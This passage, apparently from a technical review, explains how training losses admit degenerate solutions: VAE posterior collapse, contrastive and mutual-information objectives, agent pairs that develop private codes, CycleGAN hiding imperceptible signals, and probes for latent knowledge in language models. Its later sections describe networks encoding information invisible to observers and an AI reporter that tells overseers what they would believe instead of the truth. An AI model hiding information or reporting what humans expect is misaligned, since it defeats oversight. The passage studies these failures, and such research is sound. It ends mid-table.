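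In a simpler test, they generated data from a hidden variable with two values, plus noise, so that a correct code would carry 0.5 nats. A VAE trained on the usual loss matched the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of only 0.0002 nats, and dozens of random initialisations gave nearly the same result. When they trained the same model to minimise *D* + |0.5 − *R*|, which penalises any departure from the target rate, the rate was 0.4999 nats and the codes formed two clusters that matched the two hidden values.

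### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution *e*(*z*|*x*), also called the approximate posterior, equals the prior for every input. This is the VAE's version of the constant encoder, but it is harder to notice because the decoder may produce realistic samples without using the code.

The risk is greatest with an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each word or pixel from the ones before it and can in principle represent any distribution over sentences or images without using a code. A decoder that predicts every pixel separately needs the code to capture how the pixels of an image depend on one another.

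In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into the problem when they trained a VAE on text. They hoped the code would capture properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style. But with straightforward training, the rate fell to zero in nearly every run, and the model behaved like an ordinary language model.

"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" used two methods to get the encoder to put more information into the code. Annealing gives the rate a weight of zero at first and raises it gradually to 1, so the encoder can start using the code before the loss penalises it. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder, which makes the code more useful for predicting the next one. With these changes, the loss per sentence on test data was 101, of which 2 was the rate, compared with 100 for a plain language model.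 When the decoder saw no previous words, the rate rose to 15, but the model predicted the text much less well, with a loss of 125. A language model that also saw no previous words had a loss of 135.

Researchers commonly blamed the early phase of training, when the code carries little information and emptying it completely is an easy way to lower the loss. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that a VAE with a strong enough decoder should ignore the code even if the optimization is perfect. They rewrite the loss as

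E[−log *p*(*x*)] + E[KL(*e*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*|*x*))]

The first term measures how well the whole model predicts the data. In the second term, *p*(*z*|*x*) is the exact posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced *x* given the decoder and the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same.

If the decoder ignores the code, the exact posterior is the prior, which the encoder can easily match, so the second term is zero. If the decoder uses the code, the exact posterior usually has a complicated shape that a Gaussian can only approximate. Suppose that two models both score 80 on the first term, and that the approximation adds 2 nats to the loss of the one with the informative code. The model with the empty code then has the lower loss, 80 against 82, whereas the two tied in the earlier example.

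Real decoders have limits, so an informative code may still give the lower loss. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) found in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* that training can fail to reach that solution. They trained a VAE with a one-number code on artificial sequences. For 500 of these sequences, they compared the encoder's mean code with the mean of the exact posterior. Early in training, the exact posteriors began to differ between inputs while the encoder's output stayed near zero. The KL term penalises this mismatch, and training removed it by making the decoder independent of the code again.

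The code can collapse even if the decoder isn't powerful. Many VAEs for images assume that each pixel equals the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive that collapse occurs when this variance exceeds the data's variance in its most variable direction. If the data's variance in that direction is 4, for example, an assumed noise variance of 5 leaves the code with no information about the image, because the model can treat all the variation as noise. The change at the threshold is abrupt, and their experiments with several architectures agreed well with the prediction.

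*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the code is non-identifiable, meaning that the data are equally probable whatever the code is.

The later remedies also have costs:

- He and colleagues update the encoder repeatedly before each update of the decoder, until the information in the code stops rising. This usually takes fewer than five passes through the data, and the loss itself doesn't change. On two text datasets and one image dataset, the resulting models predicted held-out data better than strong autoregressive models. A rival method that refines the code separately for each input also avoids collapse, but it is more than ten times slower than ordinary VAE training.
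- Chen, Kingma and colleagues let the decoder see only a small window of nearby pixels. The decoder can then model texture by itself, and the code has to carry the overall shape. The designer must decide in advance which information belongs in the code.
- Alemi and colleagues put a weight below 1 on the rate. This is easy to do, but in the run with a weight of 0.1, the new images sampled from the prior were very poor. Setting a target rate avoids the ties, but someone has to choose the target.
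- Some methods guarantee an identifiable code by restricting the architecture. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, replace the restriction with an added loss term for reconstructing the code, and they define collapse separately for individual data points.

Work on the problem continues. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes collapse as a process that reinforces itself and proposes to counter it by equalising variances.

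### Codes that keep all the information

If an empty code is the problem, a designer might maximise the information in the code directly. The mutual information between two variables is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = E[log (*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)))]

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent. If *X* is a fair coin toss and *Y* is a copy of it, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if *Y* is always the opposite of *X*, because each variable still determines the other. In general, no reversible transformation of either variable changes the mutual information, so an encoder can meet an information objective with a poor code.

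Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, cut MNIST images in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves to maximise the mutual information between their codes. They then trained a linear probe to identify the digit from the top encoder's codes. For comparison, a linear classifier scored about 85% on the raw pixels of the top half, and networks trained directly on the labels reached about 94%.

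The first experiment used an architecture that is invertible for every setting of its weights, so the input can be recovered from the code. Processing can't add information about the other half of the image, and an invertible encoder loses none, so every setting of the weights gives the maximum mutual information. If the mutual information could be computed exactly, training would have nothing to improve. In practice, designers use estimates such as InfoNCE, the contrastive loss from the moving-dot experiment. During training, the estimate rose and the probe's accuracy rose above its accuracy on raw pixels, although the true mutual information stayed the same.

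To show that a bad encoder can attain the same maximum, Tschannen and colleagues trained the same architecture to make a linear classifier fail. The encoder's output started close to a copy of the pixels, and the classifier was 85% accurate on both. By the end of training, the classifier did significantly worse on the encoder's output than on the pixels. Similarly, a PNG file compresses an image without changing any pixel, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits.

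The useful features came from the estimation method and the architecture. Both estimates that Tschannen and colleagues tested rely on a critic, a function that scores whether a top code and a bottom code belong together. A more powerful critic can give a more accurate estimate, but encoders trained with a small neural network as the critic produced features barely better than raw pixels. A simple critic that multiplies the two codes through a matrix gave a looser estimate but better features. A plausible reason is that such a critic can only detect shared information in a form that a linear probe can also use.

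In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a plain network of similar size until both reached the same estimated mutual information. The convolutional network's codes were clearly better for classification, although the two architectures did equally well when trained on labels.

Another test added the same random noise to both halves, so that a code had to keep the noise to preserve all the mutual information. The encoders at first nearly copied the input, then became increasingly hard to invert as accuracy improved. The estimate therefore favoured codes that suppress part of the shared information. These experiments are small, but the point about invertible encoders is mathematical and holds at any scale.

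### Features that reconstruct and features that classify

Reconstruction error, like the pixel loss for video, weights every pixel equally. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured the effect on TinyImageNet, a set of small photos of everyday objects and animals. They used principal component analysis to order the directions in the images by variance, removed some of them from every image, and trained a classifier on what was left.

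Images that kept only the top directions and 90% of the pixel variance gave a test accuracy of 45%, while images that kept only the bottom directions and 20% of the variance gave 55%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets of directions overlap. In natural photos, the top directions are mostly broad patterns of light and colour, and the bottom ones contain fine detail such as edges. As in the latent action models, a small code keeps the top directions first, so it discards much of what a classifier needs.

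The mismatch depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, a code with a fifth as many dimensions as the input already served both purposes well. Backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes made the mismatch worse.

A large code has room for both kinds of feature, but the encoder learns the useful ones last. Suppose broad patterns account for 95% of the reconstruction error and fine detail for the rest. Once the encoder has learned the broad patterns, the loss is low and the reconstructions look good, but most of the information for recognising objects may still be missing. Gradient descent also learns high-variance directions faster. In natural images, variance falls exponentially across directions, so those with the lowest variance take far longer to learn. Balestriero and LeCun confirmed this order in several autoencoders, which explains why classification can keep improving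 long after the reconstructions have stopped changing visibly.

Even at the end of training, the loss is a poor guide to the quality of the code. In one experiment, pairs of autoencoders were trained on ten classes of photos, identical except that one of each pair also received a classification loss on its code. For a given reconstruction error, on training or test images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. This shows that good features need not make reconstruction worse, but not that training on reconstruction alone would find them, because the better encoders were also trained on labels.

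A common way to improve an autoencoder is to damage the input and train the network to restore the original. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for linear networks, adding Gaussian noise makes no difference to later classification. Their solution implies that keeping a direction of variance *λ* lowers the error by *λ*²/(*λ* + *σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. With *σ*² = 1, keeping a direction of variance 4 lowers the error by 3.2, and keeping one of variance 1 lowers it by 0.5. Without noise, the reductions are 4 and 1. Keeping the direction with larger variance always lowers the error more, so a code of a given size keeps the same directions with or without noise.

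Masking, which hides patches of the image, can change the order. Hiding a patch removes everything that varies within it, so masking damages some directions more than others. In the paper's calculations, masking brought reconstruction and classification into closer agreement on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, especially for small codes. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the two already agreed well, most masks did harm. The best patch size also varied between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the later task.

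### Why the methods often work

These methods have nonetheless produced some of the best image features available. Balestriero and LeCun themselves note that masking raises an autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, from about 50% to 74%, and contrastive training has rivalled training on labels. Any explanation of this success has to include the architecture and the augmentations, which are random crops, colour changes and other alterations that create different versions of an image.

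*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) separates these factors with an artificial example. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and its label depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation multiplies all the other entries by the same random factor between 0 and 1. If only the first entry matters, (1, −1, 1, 1) might become (1, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) or (1, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8). An encoder that matches the two versions ought to keep the first entry and drop the rest.

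| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Trained neural network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The bad encoder exists because the augmentation never changes a sign. A flexible network can recover the exact original from the signs, then give each original an arbitrary code. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on which input gets which code. A linear encoder can't compute signs, so it can't use this solution. It has the highest loss of the five but is almost perfect at classification.

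Saunshi and colleagues prove that if different inputs never share an augmented version, and the code is small relative to the number of inputs, then for any encoder there is another with equal or lower loss but almost chance-level accuracy. Real augmentations come close to the first condition. A network trained to match augmented images to their originals among 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class was right more than 99.5% of the time. A guarantee based only on the loss and the augmentations therefore can't explain why contrastive learning works on such images.

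Saunshi and colleagues then compared three architectures on CIFAR-10: a ResNet, which is convolutional, and two that build in fewer assumptions about images, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The three behaved much alike with the full set of augmentations but differed without random cropping. Adding a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image did not affect the ResNet, but the transformer and the Mixer then reached a much lower loss than the ResNet while classifying at close to chance. All these losses were measured on unseen images, so overfitting is not the cause.

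*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) offers a theory of such results. It shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This helps when the recovered groupings are the ones the designer cares about.

Augmentations help by removing easy features that would otherwise satisfy the loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added extra colour channels to each image that encoded a random number, and kept the number the same in both augmented versions, like the fixed speckle in the moving-dot videos. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the image. A VAE was much less affected because it still had to reconstruct the image.

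Ordinary content can have the same effect. In one experiment, SimCLR was trained on images with two handwritten digits, one of them always 20 pixels wide. As the other digit grew from 20 to 80 pixels, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.6% of an untrained network. When the network was trained on labels instead, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The designer has no easy fix here, because no standard augmentation removes a large digit and leaves a small one.

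Augmentations that change too little can also make a distorted code score better than an accurate one. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) generated data from points on a sphere and tested whether a contrastive encoder recovered the points' coordinates. When the two versions of an input could differ in every coordinate, a linear map from the code explained at least 99% of the variance in the true coordinates. When the versions always shared the first coordinate, the variance explained fell to 6% in the simplest case. They prove that shrinking the coordinates that vary, relative to the one that doesn't, gives a lower loss than any faithful copy of the sphere, because it brings the two versions closer together.

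Two changes raised the figure. Drawing the negatives from points with the same first coordinate, similar to taking them from the same video clip, raised it to 63%. Encoders built to reverse the process that generated the data reached 99%, but nobody knows that process exactly for real photos. On CIFAR-10, where the true coordinates are unknown, the only available comparison was probe accuracy. A ResNet beat a vision transformer, which beat a plain network, and the gap between the ResNet and the plain network was substantially larger without cropping.

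## Pairs of networks that succeed through a private code

Designers have also trained pairs of networks to pass messages to each other, hoping that the need to cooperate would give the messages meaning. But the loss depends only on whether the second network can use what the first one sends, so training can produce a code that works between the two networks but has little meaning outside the pair.

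### The picture-naming game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, wanted networks to develop words for concepts by playing a game. Each round uses photos of two different concepts, drawn from a list of 463 that includes cats, apples and cars. One network, the sender, receives both photos, with the target always first, and outputs one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols have no meaning at the start. The other network, the receiver, gets the symbol and the two photos in random order, and picks one of the photos. Both networks earn a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise. The loss is the negative of the average reward.

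An image classifier already trained on labelled photos first turns each photo into a long list of numbers. The two networks, usually called agents, receive this list instead of the raw pixels, so they have information about the concepts from the start.

The agents won 99% to 100% of rounds. To find out what the symbols stood for, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them, and compared the groups with 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. The highest purity was 46%, 27 points above chance. One type of sender used only two symbols and still won 99% of rounds.

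The agents can win this game without any concepts. Suppose both look only at the fifth number in each photo's list. The sender outputs symbol A if the target has the larger fifth number and symbol B if it has the smaller one. The receiver applies the same rule, so they win every round unless the two numbers are equal.

To prevent this, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the two agents different photos of the same concepts. If the target is a dog, the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The details of a particular photo no longer help, so the agents should have to rely on what dogs have in common. Purity rose from 41% to 45% with 100 symbols and from 32% to 37% with 10. The researchers took their results to suggest that the symbols captured general properties of the objects. The evidence was weak, though, because the purity expected by chance rose too. With 100 symbols,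 the margin over chance shrank from 23 points to 21.

### Success on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games and then tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise vectors instead of photos. The table shows the share of rounds won by the best run of each game. Guessing would win 50% of rounds.

| Training game | Test: same photos | Test: different photos | Test: random noise |
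|---|---|---|---|
| Same photos | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photos | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents from the different-photo game did better on noise than on the game they had trained for. The different-photo game was also much harder to learn, with only 19 of 100 random seeds reaching a reward of 80%, compared with 96 of 100 for the same-photo game.

Noise contains no dogs or apples, so a code that works on noise can't depend on recognising them. A rule like the one about the fifth number would work equally well on either kind of input. Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target within 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of them. They concluded that the sender was comparing the two inputs instead of naming a fixed property of the target. The swap test doesn't settle this, because a sender that gave each input a fixed label and used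 100 labels equally often would also give two random inputs different labels 99% of the time.

### Comparing the agents' representations

To examine what the agents had learned about photos, Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA checks whether two representations treat the same pairs of items as similar. It first computes the similarity of every pair of items within each representation, here as the cosine of the angle between their codes. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if both representations put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The codes in one representation can differ in length from those in the other.

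For example, take two dog photos and a truck photo:

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dog 1 and truck | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog 2 and truck | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The sender and receiver rank the pairs by similarity in the same order, so their RSA score with each other is 1. That order is the reverse of the input's, so each agent scores −1 against the input, and the similarities they share make no sense to a person.

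The real agents partly matched this pattern. In successful runs of the same-photo game, the score was 0.98 between the agents but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. In the four runs that failed, the agents agreed less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Two photos of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender's code, while photos of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the code. In the different-photo game, the successful agents scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input.

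### Whether the concepts were lost

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts. The noise test alone can't support that conclusion. It shows that the code can work without concepts, but agents that do represent concepts could also succeed on noise. One noise vector will happen to score slightly higher than another on whatever features the agents use for dogs, and if both agents compute those features in the same way, they can use the difference to win.

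Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, provide evidence for this. They repeated the same-photo game with a newer image model and saw the same drift away from the input. Then they added a penalty to the loss,

(1 − RSA(sender, receiver)) + (1 − RSA(sender, input)) + (1 − RSA(receiver, input))

which stopped the drift without lowering the agents' scores on photos. These agents still beat chance on noise, so success on noise is compatible with image codes that keep the input's structure. The penalty also didn't help with a harder test on pairs of similar scenes, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Preserving structure in the agents' image codes doesn't mean that the messages make use of it.

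The evidence that concepts were lost is therefore the similarity results, which show a partial loss. In the input, two photos of the same concept were 1.94 standard deviations more similar than the average pair. In the sender's code, this fell to 0.57 after the same-photo game and 1.07 after the different-photo game, so photos of the same concept were still more similar than average. For broader classes such as mammals and furniture, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.30 in the same-photo game but rose to 0.75 in the different-photo game. The networks also won 83% of rounds with different photos, which requires some feature that photos of a concept share, although it could be as superficial as a typical colour.

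RSA is also limited here because it does not apply directly to the language itself, as the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) points out. It compares the agents' codes for images, and a symbol could carry less information about the concept than the code behind it, or information about a different part of the concept.

### Why the reward permits an arbitrary code

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove that even a random assignment of messages can be optimal in a game like this. In their version, the sender receives only the target, so it can't compare the two candidates. If *P*(*m*) is the share of inputs that get message *m*, and the receiver can learn any rule at all, then the best sender for a game with two candidates is the one that minimises

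Σ *P*(*m*)²

This sum is the probability that the target and the other candidate have the same message, which is the only case where the receiver has to guess. With ten messages used equally often, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the receiver guesses in a tenth of the rounds and wins 95% overall. The formula depends only on the size of each group of inputs, not on which inputs are in it, so a code with one message for all the dogs and another for all the trucks does no better than one that sorts the photos into ten equal groups at random.

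The result is different if the receiver has to reconstruct the target from the message, with the squared distance to the original as the loss. The receiver's best output is then the average of all the inputs that share the message, and the loss becomes

Σ *P*(*m*) Var(*X* | *m*)

where Var(*X* | *m*) measures how widely the inputs with message *m* are spread. Putting unlike inputs in the same group raises this loss. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code groups similar inputs together, provided that the sender is capable of at least one code that does.

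The codes from the pick-the-target game were not entirely arbitrary. On images of coloured shapes, the spread among images given the same message was 18% lower than if the messages had been shuffled, compared with 48% lower for agents trained to reconstruct the image. Yet the agents trained to pick the target, whose code was less orderly, picked it from 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for those trained to reconstruct. Ben Zion and colleagues assume that inputs close together in Euclidean distance are also close in meaning. This is doubtful for photos, because reconstruction error gives most weight to broad patterns of light and colour.

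The choice between these objectives still matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) analyses autoencoders whose code is ordinary text as games of this kind and defines a version with each objective.

### Games with more meaningful codes

Lazaridou and colleagues' remedy of showing the agents different photos of the same concept requires someone to label the concepts. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, instead gave the sender and receiver different augmentations of the same photo, as in contrastive learning, varying the cropping, colour and blur. The receiver had to find the target among 128 photos, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The agents learned to process images from scratch, with either separate vision networks or a shared one. The last column shows how well the symbols match the photos'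 labels, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on new photos | Accuracy on noise | Match with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, separate networks | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| No augmentation, shared network | 92.8% | 84.7% | No better than chance |
| Augmentation, separate networks | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Augmentation, shared network | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

The agents with the highest accuracy on photos had the least meaningful symbols. With augmentation, some symbols stood for recognisable groups, such as birds on branches or objects that glow in the dark. Augmentation also raised the ImageNet classification accuracy of the sender's image features from below 5% to around 60%, about the same as SimCLR's. Dessì and colleagues warn that agents can fail on noise, as they should if their code is meaningful, without their symbols having human-like meanings, so they also compared the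 symbols with the labels. Success on noise may not show that a code is meaningless either, since the agents in the first row of the table did far better than chance on noise and their symbols still matched the labels better than chance.

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, measured how far such changes move agents toward a conceptual code. Their receiver ranked 128 CIFAR-10 images by how well each fitted a message of up to five symbols. If the message describes the kind of object, other images of that kind should rank near the top. The average rank of these images would be about 7 for a code that fully captures the object and about 60 for one that works like a hash, an arbitrary fingerprint of the image. Agents trained from scratch won 94% of rounds with an average rank of 57. Augmenting the two agents' images independently improved the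 rank to 42 but cut the success rate to 72%. Having the sender also predict how far its image had been rotated gave almost the same result.

Even the improved codes were much closer to a hash than to a description of the object. The agents have little reason to name the object, because about 14 of the 128 images show objects in the same category. If their messages contained only the category, they would win about 7% of rounds.

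### CycleGAN's hidden signal

In the picture-naming game, the symbols could mean anything. CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, seems to leave less room for a private code because its messages are pictures that have to look right. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found one anyway. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous.)

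They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 street maps, without telling it which photo went with which map. One network, *F*, turns a photo *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photo. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish real photos and maps from generated ones, and training pushes *F* and *G* towards images that the discriminators classify as real. This alone would allow *F* to produce a realistic map of some other place. The designers therefore added the cycle-consistency loss

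‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖

which is low if translating an image and then translating it back returns the original. The hope is that *F* will draw the roads and buildings of the photo where they belong, since *G* needs them to rebuild it.

The reconstructed photos were nearly perfect, although a map shouldn't contain enough information to produce them. It doesn't record the colour of roofs or the position of every tree, so different photos can correspond to the same map. In one case, *G* reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though that part of the generated map looked solid grey. A translation that kept only what a map normally shows would lose the dots and have a higher loss.

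The missing detail was in the map, in variations too faint to see. As a simplified example, suppose *F* paints a grey roof with brightness 200 wherever the photo has a dark dot and 202 everywhere else. The roof looks uniform to a person, but *G* can learn to read the difference. Chu and colleagues tested for such a signal in several ways:

- They increased the local contrast of the generated maps. Areas that had looked empty turned out to contain fine patterns that a real map, treated in the same way, did not have.
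- They added random noise to the map before giving it to *G*. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much damage to the reconstruction as much stronger noise. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, did very little. *G* was therefore getting most of the detail from tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction.
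- They edited a tree into a field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photo with both trees. The changes spread far beyond the trees themselves, and adding one to the map of a different place didn't reliably produce a tree.
- They started from an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until *G* produced a photo of their choice. The altered map looked the same as the original.

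The last test is an adversarial attack, a tiny change to a network's input that causes a large change in its output. As CycleGAN trained, the attack required a smaller change to the input. Chu and colleagues conclude that *G* was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while *F* was learning to produce them, since both lower the loss.

### Repairs to CycleGAN

A hidden signal can let the networks reconstruct an image even when the visible translation is wrong. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to turn video game frames into maps that colour each pixel by the type of object. In one frame, CycleGAN coloured a car as part building and part tree, yet reconstructed the car perfectly.

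Bashkirova and colleagues tried two repairs. One adds noise to the translated image during training, which changes the first part of the loss to ‖*G*(*F*(*x*) + noise) − *x*‖, so that *G* can no longer recover a faint signal. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. To measure hiding, they changed every pixel of the translation to the nearest colour that real maps use, which erases faint variations, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. They also measured how accurately the translation labelled each type of pixel.

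| Method | Game frames: rise in error | Game frames: accuracy | Aerial photos: rise in error | Aerial photos: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 22.6% | 21.8 | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 24.0% | 12.3 | 24.2% |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 23.7% | 7.5 | 24.1% |
| Trained on matched pairs | – | 40.4% | – | 30.1% |

The repairs removed between 44% and 67% of the measured hiding, but accuracy rose by less than two points and stayed well below that of a network trained on matched pairs. Much of the translation error must therefore have had another cause. The repairs helped more when the task was to replace one animated actor with another, reducing the translation error by about a third. Bashkirova and colleagues were surprised to find any hiding in this task, because each image has only one correct translation and no detail has to be lost.

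Noise may not be enough to prevent this in other systems. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a portrait-editing network that was also trained with a cycle-consistency loss. When the network added glasses to a face, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but they came back when it removed the glasses. Blurring, flipping or rotating the edited image during training didn't stop the network from hiding these details in it.

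Gao and colleagues then passed the fine detail of the original directly to the last layers of the generator, so the network no longer had to rebuild it from a hidden signal. They also added a discriminator that checks fine detail. The edited faces kept their wrinkles and moles. This method suits portraits, where the detail belongs in the output. A street map shouldn't show the dots on a roof, so that detail would have to be stored elsewhere. Chu and colleagues had suggested giving the map an extra channel, separate from the visible colours, to hold whatever the map leaves out.

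## A truth probe whose loss any yes-or-no feature can satisfy

CycleGAN's maps contained hidden details that only its partner network could decode. A language model may also represent information that its answers don't reveal, such as whether a statement is true, and researchers have trained probes to look for it. But the best-known loss for training such a probe without labels can reach zero for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

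### Two reporters with the same loss

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it still shows the diamond. However, some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get that information out of the predictor.

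The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's representation. People can label only cases they understand, so the reporter trains on simple break-ins, and the designer hopes it will also answer correctly about complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents about the vault, and the human simulator answers according to what a person would believe after watching the video. Both have the same loss on the training cases, where the person's belief is correct. If a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss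 because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Contrast-consistent search

One way to avoid copying human beliefs is to use no human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

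1. Turn each question *q* into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
2. Run both texts through the language model and record its representation of each.
3. Normalise the representations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe *p*(*x*) = σ(*θ*ᵀ*φ*(*x*) + *b*), where *φ*(*x*) is the normalised representation, *θ* and *b* are the numbers to learn, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is meant to be the probability that *x* is true.

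The loss for each question is the sum of two terms:

*L*(consistency) = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

*L*(confidence) = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, much like the constant encoder, so the loss includes the confidence term to prevent this. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is 0.85 here, so it counts as a yes.

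The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

They expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. The first results were encouraging. They tested six models on ten datasets, on topics such as review sentiment and common sense, and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after they were adjusted to choose each answer equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. CCS probes trained on one dataset usually worked on the others too.

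Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that adding correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prompts may have caused errors just by being unfamiliar. This weakens the apparent evidence that the model had knowledge missing from its answers. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

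### Every labelling has a probe with zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency argument doesn't single out truth. Their first theorem starts with any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and defines a probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). Substituting these into the loss gives

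*L*(consistency) = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

*L*(confidence) = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

The second line holds because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. So for any rule, some probe follows it exactly and has the lowest possible loss.

For example, a coin toss could decide *h* for four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin toss *h* | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Loss |
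|---|---|---|---|---|---|
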